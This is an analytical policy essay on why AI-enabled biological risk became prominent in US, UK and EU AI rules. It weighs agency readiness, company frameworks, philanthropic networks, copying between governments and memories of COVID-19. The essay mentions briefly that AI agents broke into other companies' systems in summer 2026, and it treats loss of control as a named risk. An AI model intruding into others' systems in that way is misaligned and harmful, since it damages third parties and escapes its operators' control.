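The order is US, UK, EU, as the legibility explanation predicts, and the US leads by more than two years. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* summarizes the chapter in which the commission warned that AI might let someone engineer a pathogen to be lethal or to target a genetic profile. The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021) dates the commission's report to March 1 of that year.

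This fits the explanation poorly. The commission's members came from AI and defense, and they were telling the biodefense establishment that the government should update the National Biodefense Strategy to cover a wider range of biological threats. So the most ready government had an early warning, addressed to the right people. But the next landmark, the companies' promises to the White House, came 28 months later, after ChatGPT had made AI a subject for every government.

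The commission was also addressing different risks. It worried about engineered pathogens and Chinese collection of genetic data, and did not mention chatbots that coach novices. On that newer worry, the British, American and European documents appeared within 20 weeks of one another. CSER, a Cambridge research center that studies catastrophic risks, dates the British strategy to June 12, 2023. The White House published the companies' promises in July, and the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) followed on October 30.

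Agencies this unequal would be unlikely to identify the same risk independently within the same five months. The dates better fit the explanation that they borrowed the idea from one another, particularly for the EU, whose first clear mention of it is in a joint text. A common shock would also fit, since ChatGPT and its successors reached all three governments at once.

Biosecurity officials wrote the first document only in Britain. Even there, AI was a side issue. The passage that BIVDA, a trade association for diagnostics companies, quotes from the strategy is about using AI to develop better detection systems and other biosecurity products.

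### Cyber and loss of control

All three governments had substantial cyber agencies in 2022, and none had an agency for loss of control. If routines determine which risks become prominent, cyber and biology should have become more prominent than loss of control.

In 2021, as predicted, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence named five AI threats that included cyberattack and biotechnology but not loss of control. The US executive branch still fits the prediction fairly well, since CAISI's new role in 2025 kept cyber and biology but dropped the autonomy of AI systems.

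Elsewhere, loss of control has become as prominent as biological risk. The EU's code and all three state laws give it the same legal status as biological weapons. Britain has a £27 million research fund for it, and no comparable fund for biology is publicly known. Most of this happened before AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026, so those incidents can't fully explain the change.

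ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the European Commission's press release on the code, which gave loss of control and help with chemical or biological weapons as specific examples of systemic risk. The release did not include cyberattacks among them, although the EU has a cybersecurity agency and no weapons laboratory.

Cyber risk is more prominent in AI staffing than in official statements and rules. The national cyber director helps manage CAISI, and most of the EU's safety unit has a technical background, often in cybersecurity. A government that already employs many cyber specialists can easily assign some of them to AI. Biology doesn't get the same benefit, even in the US, with its enormous biodefense budget. Having an agency seems to help a risk get staff, but to matter much less for whether officials name the risk or write rules about it.

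### What a defender can still say

The legibility explanation is easiest to defend when limited to the claim that readiness affects who is responsible for biological risk and how they test for it. The claim that readiness decides whether a government names the risk is harder to defend.

Of the two claims, the one about ownership is weaker. None of the governments compared here put a biodefense agency in charge of AI biological risk. The US chose a standards agency, Britain a new institute and the EU a market regulator. New York chose its financial regulator, which will charge AI developers for the cost of supervising them. California and Illinois chose emergency agencies, which at least deal with disasters.

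Testing is much better evidence that readiness predicts prominence. The US and the UK can use cleared specialists, the EU pays for open expertise, and the states rely on what companies report. That order closely follows readiness, which makes sense because copying a clause about biological weapons is much easier for a legislature than assembling a team of virologists with security clearances. But the pattern is easy to see only in hindsight, so anyone defending it should treat it as a prediction and check it on other governments.

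A defender can also argue that readiness keeps a risk on the agenda. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has added AI to a program it began before ChatGPT existed, and cites controlled uplift trials in support. Although the biodefense specialists came late and are using evidence that AI testers taught others to look for, they may well still be working on the problem when ministers have moved on. Four years is too short a time to tell whether readiness has this effect.

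California could be an early test of the claim about expertise. Its Office of Emergency Services may pass reports of serious incidents to the federal government, and from January 1, 2027, it must summarize them each year for the legislature and the governor. If reports about biology mostly end up with federal specialists, readiness matters for handling the risk even in a state that wrote its own law. The claim would look weaker if the office hired a few biologists and handled the reports without federal specialists.

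## Rival explanations for the prominence of biological risk

Something other than biodefense agencies may have put AI biological risk on the agenda. The danger may have been serious enough for anyone to see. AI companies may have raised it, or a small group of experts and the philanthropists who fund them. Governments may have copied one another, or COVID-19 may have left officials unusually afraid of pandemics. These explanations overlap, and some are more convincing when combined with legibility than on their own.

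### The danger itself

Biosecurity researchers and AI companies usually give the simplest explanation, which is that a biological attack could be catastrophic and AI keeps getting better at biology. The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Even a tiny probability of an attack that deadly matters. If AI raised the yearly chance of one from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 (invented figures), the expected toll would rise by 1,500 deaths a year, although most centuries would pass without such an attack.

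If biological risk is prominent because it is dangerous, three governments that see the same evidence should be about equally worried, whatever agencies they have, and their worry should grow as the evidence does. Their official statements fit the first prediction well. Danger also explains better than legibility why loss of control, which could be catastrophic too, is prominent.

Evidence explains the timing much less well. In 2023 there was hardly any evidence that chatbots helped people do biology. In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study that compared people planning a biological attack with and without a language model, and neither found a statistically significant difference. By then President Biden had signed his executive order on AI and the Bletchley summit was over.

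The best laboratory evidence came two years later, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on harmless tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

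The trial's main measure, which its designers chose in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Five of the 76 people in the internet group did (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2%), so the trial found no benefit from AI on this measure.

But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When they later pooled data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with a modest benefit, no benefit or slight harm, and it makes it look unlikely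 that mid-2025 models transformed novices' abilities.

The trial may also help explain why officials were worried before they had evidence. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% and 27%, so they expected AI to help much more than it did. Participants in the internet group became more confident over time that AI would have helped them, while those who had AI became less confident that it did. In 2023, advisers who had never watched a novice use a chatbot in the lab could sincerely have overestimated how much it helped.

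Newer evidence comes from real users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the five biological cases the company disclosed in September. All five involved researchers in places where Anthropic does not offer its models. In the first, the company's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for proposed work at a military research institute to enhance a mosquito-borne virus. In the second, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters had kept that user on its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help.

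A third user had Claude draft an entire grant application for work on dangerous viruses in about an hour. The last two users were redesigning venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes, and Claude helped with most of their requests. Anthropic had designed its filter mainly to keep novices away from known weapons.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The report therefore shows that experts in worrying places want to use American models. Most official texts describe a quite different danger, that AI will help people who could not make a weapon without it, whereas the five users already had training and, in several cases, laboratories.

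Outsiders can't check much of this. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic withheld the names, countries and agents partly because it was unsure what the researchers were trying to do. It also had commercial reasons to look vigilant. WDBO (2026) reports that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic published its report two days after one of its own researchers announced his resignation over safety concerns.

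Governments may have better evidence than the public does. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably have active offensive chemical and biological programs. If similar judgments shaped policy in 2023, danger and legibility combined to make biological risk prominent, because only a government with the right agencies would have had those judgments. On the public evidence, the danger is a much better explanation of why the concern has lasted than of why it began.

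### AI companies

AI companies knew their models before anyone else did, so they could have taught governments which risks to worry about. If they did, official documents should come after company documents and resemble them, and governments that depend on companies' goodwill for access should follow the companies most closely.

The harshest critics think AI companies benefit from fear of AI's risks. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that the companies and their allies want lawmakers "scared out of" their minds and convinced that only the industry can help. He expected strict rules on "risky" AI to favor the firms already in the lead.

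Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set early thresholds for biological danger. The table lists them in order alongside the main official texts.

| Date | Document | The danger it describes |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Companies' promises to the White House | Models that lower barriers to developing or using weapons |
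| September 2023 | Anthropic's framework | A model that substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example with biological weapons |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | A model that makes CBRN weapons substantially easier for non-experts |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's framework | A model that lets someone with basic training create a CBRN threat, or an expert create a new kind |
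| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's framework | A model that significantly helps a non-expert develop a known biological threat, or an expert a new one |
| June 2024 | Final text of the AI Act | Models that lower barriers to developing or using weapons |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | A model that significantly lowers barriers for malicious actors, or increases the harm they could do |

The common claim that companies had biological thresholds before governments wrote rules is true for the EU and the American states. In Washington, only Anthropic's framework came before the executive order, and only by six weeks. The July promises came before all of the frameworks, but the White House and the companies negotiated them together, so they don't show which side brought up biology.

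The structure of the EU code is better evidence of company influence than its wording. The code's safety frameworks, which match tiers of capability with safeguards, follow a practice that companies began in 2023. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) already had this structure and asked readers whether a standard set of tiers was emerging. It listed research on AI governance and "international approaches" among its sources, and the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) added "industry best practice".

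Company leaders also had access to heads of government. According to the New Statesman (2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, briefed Rishi Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened humanity's existence. In November 2024 Hassabis was a guest at a meeting of Keir Starmer's cabinet. Sunak later asked ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' new jobs, for clearance to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic (ACOBA, *Business Appointment Application*, 2025). He had left office in 2024, so the job is weak evidence about his reasons in 2023. Hassabis's briefing was also apparently about AI risk in general.

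The theory that companies talk about biological risk because it costs them little has become harder to believe. Anthropic switched on stronger protections against CBRN misuse when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and must have lost customers among biologists. A defender of the theory could answer that the block allowed Anthropic to sell the model to everyone else.

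A more serious problem is that the companies may have taken the idea from government. CBRN was a government category long before any company adopted it, and Anthropic based its "AI Safety Levels" loosely on biosafety levels, the American government's grades of laboratory containment. If developers chose biology because security institutions had already provided the vocabulary and the specialists to consult, then legibility influenced the companies too, and governments were learning from them ideas that had come from their own biodefense agencies.

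### Experts and funders

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has spent heavily on research into both AI and pandemics. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and includes many people who worry about human extinction.

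If this network set priorities, the three governments should show the same concerns at about the same time, even though their agencies differ, and those concerns should match the funders' interests. The concerns largely do match those interests, since biological risk and loss of control are the two AI risks that effective altruists have worked on most. Of the five explanations, this one gives the most specific account of why an established danger and a speculative one became prominent together.

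The American links are the best documented. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that in 2022 the foundation set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon pays the salaries of technology specialists who work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, led the Senate's work on AI with three other senators, each of whom had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The office of one of the three, Todd Young, said its biosecurity fellow was mostly helping with his role on the biotechnology commission.

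In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk and $10 million for work on biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been the founding director of CSET, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. He later worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House, and in September 2023 he became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

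RAND then helped write the executive order. In a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024), Senator Ted Cruz asked Matheny to explain how. Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" drafts, particularly for section 4, which contained the provisions on CBRN threats. He also claimed that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to a Senate panel a month earlier. The letter is openly partisan, and much of it accuses the Biden administration of censorship, but readers can check the six recommendations against the order.

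Critics make two complaints. The first is that the network draws attention away from bias, misinformation and lost privacy, as Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thinks it does. In Europe, AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a similar argument. It objects to the "outsized resources" of effective altruism and longtermism, although AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously. The second complaint is about conflicts of interest. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not draft laws on matters where their funders might gain.

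The people they criticize reject both complaints. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that the foundation had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows, and that many of its grantees did not share its concern about catastrophe. He called the idea that money motivated the foundation "misguided". Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the program had no policy goals and did not select fellows for their beliefs about AI. In an August 2022 document that Politico found, the foundation wrote that the program would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity.

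RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that strict rules prevented funders from influencing its analysis. On the executive order, he said that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results (DailyAI, *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order*, 2023). CSET said that it chose its projects with complete independence. Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny brought from CSET to the White House, told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff" (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). The policy at issue in his case was chip exports, which have little to do with biology.

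The British evidence also points away from biology. Byline Times (2023) reported that Paul Christiano, a member of the Frontier AI Taskforce, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, his employer at the time. The science ministry did not respond when Byline Times asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Christiano works on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, so his appointment may help explain Britain's interest in loss of control, but it does not explain the involvement of virologists. He later worked for the US government at NIST.

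The vice-chairs who helped draft the EU code included Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped set up the British institute. GovAI and FAR.AI, which both work on the Commission's CBRN contract, have received Open Philanthropy grants. SecureBio works for both Washington and Brussels. Most of these connections, however, date from after the AI Act's text on biological weapons was settled.

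People may agree with their funders without the money having caused the agreement. As the Washington Examiner points out, donors often choose people who already share their views. Two of the novice trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group founded by the leading AI companies) and Sentinel Bio (a biosecurity grantmaker), each had a representative on its advisory board. Encouragingly, the researchers still published a null result, which was unlikely to help a funder who wanted to alarm governments.

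The change of president in 2025 was the closest thing to a test of these explanations. The network lost much of its access to the White House, so loss of control and biological risk should both have become less prominent if its influence explained their prominence. Loss of control did drop out of CAISI's official role, but biological risk stayed. This supports the legibility explanation, or at least suggests that biosecurity had an audience that didn't depend on the network. The evidence is imperfect, though, because the Johns Hopkins center that pressed for the biosecurity measures in Trump's AI Action Plan is a longtime Open Philanthropy grantee.

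### Copying between governments

Governments that lack expertise can take their priorities from governments that have it. If this explains the prominence of biological risk, official texts should share phrases, the less experienced governments should have adopted the priority later, and they should have written about it before they had the staff and testing to match. The EU and the American states fit all three predictions.

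In the EU this copying was partly a legal requirement. Article 56(1) of the AI Act requires the code to take "international approaches" into account, and the final version of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* cites that requirement directly above its list of four risks. The first draft gave standards from AI safety institutes as an example of such approaches, and the best-known institutes at the time were British and American. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the AI Act itself as inspired by the G7's code of conduct.

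The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice defined CBRN risk using the White House's phrase about "weapons development, design, acquisition, and use" almost unchanged. It listed six risks, with cyberattack first and CBRN second. By July 2025 CBRN was first of four. The new order may mean little, since the four risks carry the same duties. But a process with hundreds of participants kept biological risk on the core list and removed discrimination, which has strong roots in European law.

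The *International AI Safety Report* is another channel. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit, and dozens of countries, the EU and the UN nominated advisers to it. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Every participating government therefore received the same summary of the evidence on biological weapons, including governments that lacked the expertise to write their own.

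The report also influenced the EU through the people who wrote it. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the report, chaired the working group on technical safeguards for the EU code. Daniel Privitera, one of the report's lead writers, was a vice-chair of the same group.

The International AI Safety Report cannot be the source of the AI Act's passage on CBRN weapons, because negotiators agreed on the Act's rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, five months before the interim report. It also doesn't explain why CBRN moved to the top of the list in the EU's code of practice, because the January 2025 report discusses cyberattack before biological attack.

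Copying also can't explain where the concern started, because the government that wrote the first text had to get the idea from an agency, a company or an outside expert. Nor does it explain why Britain hired its own biologists, which took much more effort than borrowing a phrase. Copying is a strong explanation for the EU's wording, but it explains almost nothing about the US.

### COVID-19 and the anthrax letters

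People find a danger easier to imagine when they have lived through something like it. In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax to American news organizations and two senators, and five people died. COVID-19 later affected every minister and official in the US, UK and EU, so a warning about engineered pathogens would have sounded far less abstract in 2023 than in 2019.

This explanation seems to have few committed advocates, and most of the evidence for it is indirect. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) reports that policymakers were "in a state of panic" that June, after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The statement's drafters evidently expected the memory of disease to draw attention to AI, but they were concerned with AI in general and did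 not mention biological weapons.

If memories of COVID-19 explain the prominence of biological risk, all three governments should have developed similar concerns, with an emphasis on pandemics whatever their cause. Their similar statements in 2023 fit that prediction. Memories of the anthrax letters should have made the US more worried than the others about deliberate attack. This is harder to assess, since Britain's institute and MI5 have emphasised attackers at least as much as American officials have.

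The anthrax case also doesn't explain why the 2023 executive order and the company frameworks focus mostly on amateurs. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's own biodefense institute at Fort Detrick, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Officials who had learned from that case would worry about trained insiders.

Memories of COVID-19 have also weakened support for biosecurity. Anger about the handling of the pandemic made vaccines and public health agencies political targets in the US, and the health department's 2025 cuts affected both. Yet the same government kept biological risk in its AI policy. If the pandemic explains the concern about AI, it must also explain the cuts, so it doesn't predict much about policy.

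Past disasters probably mattered most through the institutions created in response to them. The anthrax letters led to new American laboratories and laws, and the pandemic led to HERA and Britain's 2023 strategy. If the memory of disasters worked this way, it is an earlier step in the legibility explanation. It is a rival explanation only if it influenced presidents and prime ministers directly, before any agency briefed them.

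### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Relation to legibility | Evidence that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The danger itself | Compatible, if agencies amplified a credible danger | Secret assessments from 2022 and 2023, and whether policy changed when test results did |
| AI companies | Compatible, if companies took their categories from security agencies | Early drafts of company frameworks, and records of which specialists advised on them |
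| Experts and funders | Competes, if outsiders brought in a risk that agencies had ignored | Successive drafts of the 2023 executive order, with the author of each change |
| Copying | Competes in the EU, but compatible if American or British agencies shaped the original text | Negotiating drafts of the AI Act from late 2023 |
| Memory of disasters | Compatible, if it worked through the agencies that disasters created | Interviews with leaders' advisers, and a comparison with badly hit countries that have no biodefense agency |

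The drafts of the executive order would probably be the most useful evidence for deciding between these explanations. If the White House biosecurity team wrote the CBRN provisions before RAND sent anything, RAND's drafts would have improved a policy that biodefense officials had already started, and the legibility explanation would look much stronger. If the provisions first appeared in a RAND draft and the biosecurity team only corrected the details, the network would be mostly responsible for them.

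Even then, it would be hard to separate outsiders from the security establishment. RAND has advised the American military since the 1940s and runs a research center for the Department of Homeland Security. A RAND analyst with an Open Philanthropy grant belongs to both groups, so researchers would need to know whether the idea came from RAND's defense work or from its newer program on AI.

Interviews could fill gaps in the documents, but the people involved have reasons to misremember. Advisers like to claim credit for a successful policy, and RAND's part in the order has become politically awkward. Specific questions would help, such as when an official first saw biology in a draft and who had commented on that draft. Researchers should also ask biodefense officials what they tried and failed to get onto the agenda, since a list of successes would make any agency look influential.

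Many of these papers will stay closed for years. The public can't request Biden's presidential records until January 2030, and British departments normally have 20 years to send their files to the National Archives. The EU is the best place to start because anyone can ask its institutions for documents now. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) invited participants to comment separately on the list of systemic risks. Their answers would show whether companies, researchers, campaigners or national governments argued for keeping CBRN on the list, and whether any of them worked in biodefense.
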